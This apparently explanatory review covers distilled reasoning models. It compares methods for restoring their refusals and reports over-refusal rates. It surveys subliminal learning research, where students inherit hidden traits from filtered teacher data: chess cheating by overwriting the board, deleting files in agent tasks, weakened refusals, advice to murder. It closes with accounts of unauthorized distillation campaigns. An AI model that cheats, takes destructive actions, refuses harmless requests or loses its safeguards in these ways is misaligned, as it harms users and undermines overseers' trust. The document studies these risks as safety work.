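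*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) needs no written refusals. It trains students to open their traces on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the trace untrained. Training the 8B student this way took 1.5 minutes, compared with nearly eight hours for SafeChain. The student's share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to zero, and the success rate of attacks in which another model keeps revising the prompt fell from 95.0% to 26.3%. Under those attacks, the student repeated the phrase more than eight times per response, although training had placed it only at the start. However, the student's MATH-500 score fell from 90.4% to 84.0%.

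### Using the student's own refusals

Training on another model's text can change a student's usual way of reasoning. *ThinkSafe*, the off-policy form of self-distillation, avoids this by training the student on its own filtered refusals. It uses SafeChain's prompts, and the student answers the harmless ones without any special instruction.

The paper gives a mathematical argument for this. Let $p_0$ be the student before repair and $\alpha$ the probability that its response to a given prompt passes the safety filter. Let $p_0^+$ be the distribution of its responses that do pass. If the training responses follow some other distribution $r$ that also passes the filter, then

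$$\mathrm{KL}(r \parallel p_0) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \parallel p_0^+).$$

The first term is the cost of requiring safe responses, and it is the same for every dataset. The second is zero only when the training responses match the student's own safe ones. Suppose 25% of the student's responses pass, so the first term is 1.39. Of those, 80% are brief apologies and 20% are long discussions of policy. A teacher that writes 10% apologies and 90% discussions adds

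$$0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15.$$

ThinkSafe doesn't quite reach the minimum divergence on harmful prompts, because the refusal instruction also changes the student's wording. A small divergence doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. But the student predicts its own traces much better than STAR-1's. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's, roughly the difference between choosing among one or two equally likely tokens and choosing among seven.

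The researchers used LoRA to retrain the R1 students with each method. One method, SafeKey, uses STAR-1's examples and adds a training component to strengthen the model's internal safety signals. In the table, ASR is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, over-refusal comes from XSTest, and the mathematics score is the average of three tests.

| | 7B: ASR | 7B: over-refusal | 7B: math | 8B: ASR | 8B: over-refusal | 8B: math |
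|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 57.9 | 1.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 74.2 |
| SafeChain | 50.5 | 0.4 | 76.8 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 71.4 |
| STAR-1 | 49.9 | 2.4 | 75.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 71.5 |
| SafePath | 57.6 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 49.7 | 0.4 | 72.7 |
| SafeKey | 41.7 | 7.2 | 74.7 | 25.1 | 8.0 | 69.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 39.2 | 0.4 | 77.8 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 74.7 |

ThinkSafe did best on both safety and mathematics for the 7B student. For the 8B student, STAR-1 was clearly safer, while ThinkSafe kept more reasoning ability. Most of the reasoning gap comes from AIME, a contest with only 30 problems, where the ThinkSafe student scored 48.8% and the STAR-1 student 40.4%. Their MATH-500 scores differed by about one point. No method worked well on the 1.5B student, whose attack success rate fell from 67.0% to 55.9% at best.

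These results probably understate what STAR-1 and SafePath can do. The retrained 7B STAR-1 student answered 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts harmfully, compared with 1.0% in the STAR-1 paper, which trained all the weights. The results are useful for someone who plans to use LoRA, but they are weak evidence about the original teams' repaired models.

ThinkSafe is also much faster than on-policy self-distillation. On Qwen3-0.6B, it took about 3 hours instead of 37, and the resulting model was similarly safe but slightly worse at reasoning.

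### The cost in over-refusal

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026) tested SafePath and STAR-1 versions of the 7B student. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with STAR-1. Neither version carried out any openly stated harmful request, but when the harmful aim had to be inferred from scattered pieces, the SafePath version still served it 18% of the time and the STAR-1 version 45%.

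The over-refusal figures are far above the 0.0% and 2.4% in the ThinkSafe comparison for the same student and benchmark. The most likely reason is the lighter LoRA training in that comparison, which also left the students much less safe. The STAR-1 paper supports the higher figures, reporting over-refusal of about 31% across two students.

RealSafe-R1 shows how large the problem can get. The table gives the share of XSTest prompts before and after repair.

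| Student | Harmful prompts fully answered (%) | Harmless prompts fully refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 52.5 → 9.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| 7B | 54.5 → 1.5 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| 8B | 66.0 → 10.5 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| 14B | 68.5 → 9.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| 32B | 69.0 → 15.5 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

The paper calls the increase "slight", which is hard to accept when the 7B student refuses nearly nine in ten harmless prompts. Even the 32B student declined to explain how best to "execute a risky plan". The claim that repair didn't compromise reasoning also needs a small qualification. Average scores held steady or rose for most sizes, but those averages include a truthfulness test on which every student improved, and coding scores fell slightly at all five sizes.

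The main cause of over-refusal is probably a lack of harmless examples in the training data. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 contain only harmful prompts, and SafePath's 7B student trained on nothing else. More than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, and SafeChain's 8B student fully refused only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in RealSafe-R1's tests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests as similar but harmless ones, then added 915 of these to the dataset with R1's answers. Average over-refusal fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, while the attack success rate rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

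Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Chinese tests of the R1 students, trained the whole series, including R1 itself, on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples to make the models safer. They found no notable loss of reasoning ability. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18.4 points, but harmful answers fell by only 1.5 points. Most of the new refusals must have replaced answers that the benchmark hadn't counted as harmful, and some of those may have been good answers.

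### Counting harmful answers and needless refusals

Percentages make these options hard to compare, because most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service uses the 8B student and gets 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful and 9,900 harmless. The rates from the ThinkSafe comparison would give these counts.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
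| Before repair | 52 | 40 |
| SafeChain | 44 | 158 |
| SafePath | 50 | 40 |
| SafeKey | 25 | 792 |
| ThinkSafe | 25 | 158 |
| STAR-1 | 14 | 1,188 |

SafeKey is easy to rule out, because it allows as many harmful answers as ThinkSafe and refuses five times as many harmless requests. Choosing between ThinkSafe and STAR-1 is harder. STAR-1 prevents about 11 more harmful answers and refuses about 1,030 more harmless requests, or 95 for each harmful answer prevented. In general, if a share $s$ of requests is harmful, this ratio is

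$$\frac{1-s}{s} \times \frac{\text{increase in over-refusal}}{\text{decrease in ASR}}.$$

The ratio falls to about 9 when 10% of requests are harmful and rises to about 960 when 0.1% are. STAR-1 therefore makes more sense for a service that attracts many attackers than for one that helps children with homework.

The calculation overstates the number of refusals because XSTest's harmless prompts are written to look dangerous. If only 5% of harmless requests were like that and the student answered all the others, the student trained with STAR-1 would refuse about 51 more requests than the one trained with ThinkSafe, instead of 1,030. That is about 5 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer should measure over-refusal on requests from its own users and consider how serious the harmful answers are, since the calculation counts an insult and working malware equally.

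The type of harmful request can also change which method looks better. If 1% of requests to the 7B student that Fu and colleagues tested were openly harmful, STAR-1 would add 123 needless refusals for each harmful request it stopped, and SafePath would add 140. If users hid their harmful aims instead, STAR-1 would add 166 and SafePath 82.

### When to repair and when to distill again

Repair makes sense when the student reasons well and fails mainly on plainly harmful requests. It may be the only option for someone who downloaded the student and doesn't have its training data. A quick test is to tell the student to refuse and see whether it does. If it usually does, ThinkSafe is a sensible first method. If it doesn't, the student needs refusals from a stronger teacher, and a good place to start is STAR-1's examples plus harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A company that hosts the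 model can also force an empty trace on requests that a classifier flags, which requires no training.

Distilling again is better when the original data caused the problem and the developer can change them. Suppose the student learned from its teacher to give slanted answers about Taiwan. Training it to refuse malware requests won't correct those answers, but removing the teacher's slanted answers from the data and distilling again should. A new run is also worth considering when every repair that lowers the ASR enough makes the student refuse too many harmless requests. The developer can then mix safety examples into the main training set, as Microsoft did for Phi-4-reasoning.

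None of these papers compares a repaired student with one distilled again from better data, so a developer who has the resources for both should try them on a small student first. But results from a small student can be misleading if the training is too light. The 1.5B student barely improved with LoRA in the ThinkSafe comparison, but its average ASR fell from 64.2% to 9.7% when Wang and colleagues trained all its weights on STAR-1. If the student also needs fine-tuning for a task, the developer should do that before the repair, because even training on harmless data can weaken the restored refusals.

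## Checking for traits that pass through filtered data

Removing a teacher's bad answers and distilling again works only if someone can recognize the bad answers. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it. When models copied ChatGPT's style, by contrast, anyone could see that style in the training answers. Developers can't rely on a filter to stop a trait that nobody can see in the data, so they have to check the student for it.

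### The number-sequence experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues described and repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The teacher is an ordinary assistant with an added system prompt, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same assistant, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and ask it about its favorite animal in 50 ways.

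*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical training example. The prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers. A teacher model told to love owls continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436, without mentioning owls.

Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found it for only a few animals, including cats and pandas. Later experiments with other training settings produced stronger effects in the same model. In one by Feng and colleagues, a student model trained on 25,800 sequences named the cat as its favorite animal in 87% of answers.

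Cloud and colleagues also tried a malicious teacher, made by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. They removed malformed answers and numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data, but the students still picked up some of the teacher's malicious behavior. The headline of Hughes's (2026) news report on the research, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, comes from a student's advice, although the training data contained no references to violence.

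Some of the same researchers have since tested more complicated behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated, for example by overwriting the board, in a chess game it couldn't win otherwise. They trained three students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students cheated in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the starting model. Students trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher, or from randomly altered teachers, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself.

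Skills can also pass through filtered data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and kept only its answers to unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

The chess students had more than the numbers to learn from, because they trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the mapping, while a student trained only on the teacher's text learned just the answer format. Training on a teacher's probabilities (logit distillation) can therefore pass on traits that training on the same teacher's text doesn't.

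### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not transfer through numbers when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

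A simplified derivation shows the idea. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small fine-tuning step changes the teacher's weights by $\delta$. For a prompt $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

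$$\Delta = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\right]\delta.$$

The inner product of this change with the teacher's change is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J(x)\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This holds for any set of prompts, including requests for numbers. If the teacher's fine-tuning changed its answers to those prompts at all, the inner product is positive, and the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. If $\delta$ was a gradient step toward preferring owls, a small enough move in that direction increases the student's preference for owls too.

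In a simple model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, both starting at zero, the score for a certain number is $u + v$ and the score for "owl" is $u$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $u$ by 1, which also raises the number score by 1. The student, which also starts at zero, then trains to match only the teacher's number score. Both weights affect that score equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.5, which raises the owl score by 0.5. In a student with different internals, the number score might depend only on weights that don't affect "owl", so matching it would leave the owl score unchanged.

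The theorem covers small steps and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also fits a fine-tuned teacher better than the teacher in the number experiment, which has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a system prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states, and that the student learns to reproduce that vector. Traits that the researchers couldn't induce by adding the vector directly didn't transfer through numbers either.

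A single vector doesn't seem to explain everything that passes to the student. When Dubiński and colleagues optimized a vector for letter counting, it scored 48.8%, lower than their best student. On texts with more occurrences of the letter than any text in the teacher's training data, that student was right 11.1% of the time, while the vector produced no correct answers.

Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait, so developers have no single statistic to screen for. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier studies of larger assistants, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect, which suggests that their order mattered.

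### Transfer between different models

A different starting model reduces the risk but doesn't always remove it. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small raw models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any student of an unbiased teacher did. The table shows some of their results, including the typical gain among those students.

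| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is statistically significant, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but it makes a large difference. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

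In larger assistants, number sequences have rarely carried traits from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

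Using a teacher from another model family may offer less protection when the training data are prose than when they are numbers. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions and a filter removes any answer that mentions the subject of that preference. These preferences have still passed between model families. But later work found that the filtered answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading the answers.

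On-policy distillation may also be riskier than training on text because it gives the student the teacher's probabilities directly. The previous sections recommended it for teaching a student to stop partway through a harmful answer. When Tang and colleagues used it, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This happened even though the student wrote all the text and the researchers screened out references to bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. A developer could do the same for another trait, but few will know which trait to worry about.

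### Unsafe habits in agents

An agent that prefers deleting files can do harm, unlike a model that prefers owls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right choice, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge" and "wipe", then trained a fresh copy of Llama 8B on the remaining plans.

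The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service. It could delete the account, or instead suspend it or flag it for review. In the simpler test, the student wrote a plan, and none of it was executed. In the multi-turn test, it had up to eight turns, its tool calls took effect, and it could look things up before acting. The table gives the results in percent.

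| | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, multi-turn | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of a format-matched teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The two control students show why comparing a student with the starting model isn't enough. Fine-tuning had shortened all the teachers' plans to about ten words, usually naming one action, while the starting model wrote about 65 words and made several tool calls. A student trained on such short plans learns to commit to an action immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. This is probably why the student of the random-task teacher chose a destructive action 16.4% of the time, although its teacher had no deletion habit.

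The format-matched teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deletion-prone teacher, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its student trained on plans in the same style, but from a teacher without the deletion habit. In the multi-turn test, the deletion-prone teacher's student chose a destructive first action 20.0 percentage points more often than this control student. That gap is the best estimate of the effect of the teacher's deletion habit on its student. The 34.3-point gap in the plan-only test also includes the effect of terse plans.

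The results varied widely between training runs. Three students, trained with different random seeds, made a destructive first choice in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the plan-only trials. Dang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in total, but more trials can't make up for having only three students. The average of 35.5% is therefore rough, with a standard error across students of about 15 points, though all three students made destructive first choices more often than the starting model.

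Adding another language model to check the data didn't help. It correctly flagged five test examples of disguised deletion, then found one bad plan that the keyword filter had missed. After the researchers removed that plan and retrained the students, the average rate of destructive choices was 41.8%, higher than before. One student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after this single removal, another sign that the training was unstable.

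The filter may have passed on some information through its choice of which plans to remove. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans in the three runs, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. In the first run, only 22 of the 60 original tasks had any plans left. A reviewer could read each remaining plan, find nothing wrong, and miss the pattern of which tasks had disappeared. This selection can't be the whole explanation, because larger Qwen students also picked up the habit when the filter kept most of their data. The 14B student made a destructive first choice on 33.1% of tasks, compared with 3.8% for its starting model.

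The habit also transferred less reliably between model families. The three Qwen 7B students of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for their starting model, but one fell to 3.6%. In a more realistic test with real shell commands, a student used an overly permissive file setting first in 2 of 26 tasks. The starting model never did, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

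When a task explicitly forbade deletion, all but one of the students still obeyed at least 97% of the time, and the other obeyed about 86% of the time. Their general ability also barely changed. A developer who tested only obedience and general ability would probably have approved these students.

### How much of a weakened refusal gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues measured the same kind of transfer for refusals in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026). They weakened the refusals of two assistants by pushing the models' internal states away from the refusal direction. Each weakened teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same assistant on those answers. They also trained a control student on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts.

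They then compared the attack success rates (ASRs) of teachers and students on 100 harmful prompts. Their transfer ratio is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's ASR} - \text{control student's ASR}}{\text{weakened teacher's ASR} - \text{normal teacher's ASR}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's loss of refusals reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. For example, the most heavily weakened Qwen teacher had an ASR of 92%, up from 4%. Its student's ASR was 60%, and the control's was 6%, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61.

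| Strength of weakening | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher → student | Llama-2-7B: teacher → student | Qwen ratio | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% → 6% | 1% → 2% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 23% → 12% | 14% → 1% | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% → 25% | 45% → 5% | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% → 41% | 94% → 25% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% → 60% | 97% → 33% | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Llama students kept nearly all their refusals until the teacher had lost almost all of its own, while Qwen students lost some refusals with every teacher in the table. Training on harmless answers did little damage by itself in the control students, so most of the loss came from the weakened teachers.

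It isn't clear how subliminal this transfer was. A teacher with weakened refusals may answer harmless questions slightly more eagerly or less cautiously, and the students may have learned that visible manner. Konig and colleagues also didn't include teachers pushed in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of this size produces students that refuse less. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers to the harmful test prompts were incoherent, so the result at strength 0.20 is more trustworthy.

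A teacher that answers harmful requests can weaken a student's refusals even if nobody sends the teacher a harmful prompt. A developer who uses a teacher only to generate recipes and spreadsheet formulas should still test how it handles harmful requests.

### Does it happen only with LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. A LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions its change to each weight matrix can have. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and weak at low and high ranks. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

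They also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt. The next table shows the percentage of their students' answers that named wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher at rank 32.

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default ("You are Qwen…") | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
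| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

When the training and testing prompts differed, the figures in each column were similar. They probably reflect how often the model names wolves with that prompt anyway. In the students trained with Qwen's prompt, most of the effect came from changes the LoRA made while the model processed the word "Qwen".

Later work has overturned much of the claim about LoRA. Feng and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer the preference with 25,800 examples, as Nief and colleagues had found, but transferred it strongly with 500,000. The examples had to be distinct, since repeating 10,000 of them 40 times worked much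 less well at high ranks.

Transfer also occurred without LoRA in other experiments. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning in a 160M model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training students on numbers changed the images they generated, and fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats drew cats more often than the original model did.

The objection still matters for the safety results. Dang and colleagues, Konig and colleagues, and Dubiński and colleagues trained their students with LoRA or a compressed version of it. Nobody has shown that a deletion habit, weakened refusal or cheating at chess passes to a fully fine-tuned student. The 500,000-example result makes such transfer plausible in large distillation runs, such as DeepSeek's with 800,000 examples, but those datasets are far more varied than number sequences.

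Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default prompt used in training. We can't infer from it whether unsafe habits are equally fragile, since Nief and colleagues studied simple preferences, mainly for animals. It also doesn't explain the strong results in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models.

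Evidence conflicts on whether keeping the student close to its starting model reduces trait transfer. Feng and colleagues found that penalizing large weight changes strengthened transfer, perhaps because a general preference is a simpler change to learn than thousands of separate sequences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead penalized changes in the model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. This substantially reduced transfer and kept much of the improvement on the intended task. The two penalties work differently, so both results may be right, but developers would have to measure a penalty's effect to know whether it helps.

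### What fails to pass

A planted trigger makes a model misbehave only when a particular word or phrase appears. Most planted triggers do not pass to a student trained on harmless data, but *Pay Attention to the Triggers* shows that some can be made to pass.

Distillation can also fail to pass on abilities that were suppressed in the original model, which is useful when a developer wants to remove them. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing an ability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, but much of the ability usually remains in the model's weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that fine-tuning could bring the ability back even after they trained a model to imitate another that had never learned it.

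They then trained a student with random initial weights on the outputs of a model that had undergone unlearning. The student learned the visible behavior without the suppressed ability. Fine-tuning couldn't restore the ability nearly as easily, because the student had never learned it and the teacher's answers no longer showed it. This fits the derivation above, since a student can't learn from a difference in the teacher's weights that has no effect on the teacher's outputs.

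Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model and distilling the unlearned model into that copy. More noise removes the ability more thoroughly but takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. Those comparisons used synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, so the savings may differ for a large assistant.

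Most distillation wouldn't bring this benefit, because the student usually starts from an ordinary pretrained model. Suppose a developer removes knowledge of dangerous viruses from a teacher, then distills the teacher into Llama. If Llama learned the same facts in pretraining, the student may retain them.

### Checks a distiller can run

The simplest check is whether the teacher and student share a starting model, though this can be hard to establish if the teacher's maker doesn't disclose its base. If they do share one, hidden transfer is much more likely, so the developer should test the teacher more thoroughly or consider one from another family. In self-distillation, the teacher and student always share a starting model, but this adds little risk if they differ only in a safety instruction that the developer wrote.

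The developer should then test the teacher without any output filter, including on tasks that won't be used in distillation. For an agent, that means giving it ambiguous tasks with both drastic and mild options. The number of mild options affects how clearly a bad habit shows. With only one, Dang and colleagues' starting model chose a destructive action 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%. If the teacher has a serious bad habit, replacing it is better than filtering its answers.

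After filtering, the developer should check what the filter removed. If it removed 2% of the answers to most prompts but 90% of those about user accounts, the teacher probably has a problem with user accounts, and the missing prompts could themselves carry information. The developer could try replacing the removed answers with another model's, so that the final set covers the same prompts as before. Nobody has tested this on Dang and colleagues' data.

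The most informative check is to train a control student, like the one proposed for DeepSeek-R1's distilled models, on answers from a teacher that lacks the suspected habit. Each version of the student needs at least three training runs. A developer who had trained only Dang and colleagues' second student would have measured 8.8%, barely above the format-matched control's 6.9%, and might have concluded that no trait had passed from the teacher to the student.

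Students trained without the trait can also help when the developer doesn't know what to look for. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a student's next-token probabilities with those of several such students and looked for words that had become unusually likely. The comparison revealed traits that a single word could express, such as a favorite animal. The full method, which also tried to remove the trait, didn't work for a broader behavior, so it can't replace tests of what the student does. Another defense combines the outputs of models trained on different datasets, so that a trait in a minority of the datasets doesn't show in the combined output. The individual models can still learn the trait, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

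The tests should cover related traits as well as the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, ran 900 comparisons in which a teacher preferred a particular color, city or other item. In 75.3% of them, the student's probability for some other item rose by a larger factor than its probability for the teacher's favorite. When the teacher was told to love emerald, for example, the student's probability for "green" rose by a larger factor than its probability for "emerald". Similarly, a developer worried about file deletion should also check whether the student closes accounts, overwrites records or stops backups.

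Results also depend on how the question is asked. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories. To check for a safety habit, the developer should therefore watch the student do ordinary work as well as ask it directly what it would do. Agents should be able to investigate before acting, as in the multi-turn test, so that haste isn't scored as a destructive habit. The developer should run each test with the system prompt used in training, with the one planned for deployment, and with no system prompt, since a trait may appear in only one of these conditions.

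Testing several checkpoints also helps, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that traits could spike and then fade during training. Some of these shifts appeared even when the teacher had no preference, which is another reason to track a control student. The final tests have to use the student the developer plans to release. A pilot with 25,000 examples and full fine-tuning might show no transfer, even though the same teacher's data could pass on the trait in a run with 500,000 examples or with a low-rank LoRA.

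## Judging a model distilled without the teacher's permission

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of secretly distilling their models, and Anthropic argued that the resulting students lack the teachers' safeguards. Tests of some of the accused companies' models show that attackers can easily get past their refusals, but they don't show that distillation is the reason.

### What the companies allegedly collected

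In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic named three companies that it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| | Exchanges | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe rewrites |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
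| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek made the fewest requests, but some bear directly on safety behavior. It had Claude score answers against a rubric so the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

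Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation, meaning the systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help build another. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence for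 this. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

That month, three US agencies extended the accusations to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released R1 and V3 months before either teacher came out, so that part of the list can apply only to later versions.

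The amount of data also varied enormously between companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that even divided among the three companies, this would exceed R1's fine-tuning data, about 6.4 billion tokens, by orders of magnitude. But if all the exchanges were equally long, DeepSeek's share would be only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, while MiniMax's would be roughly 120 to 310 billion. On these figures, Claude could have shaped MiniMax's models much more than DeepSeek's, although Anthropic may not have detected every exchange.

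### How the safety claim changed

In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" their teachers' safeguards, and that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published the same day, warns that distilled models can code well yet have picked up "little, if any, of the safety training" their teachers had.

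By October, Anthropic had changed its wording. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation lets companies build near-frontier models that have, "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". It cites Zhipu as an example of a company that distilled cyber capabilities from US models.

OpenAI made a similar case in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents distillation as a safety issue. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI is concerned that student models gain abilities with both defensive and offensive uses, such as finding ways into computer systems.

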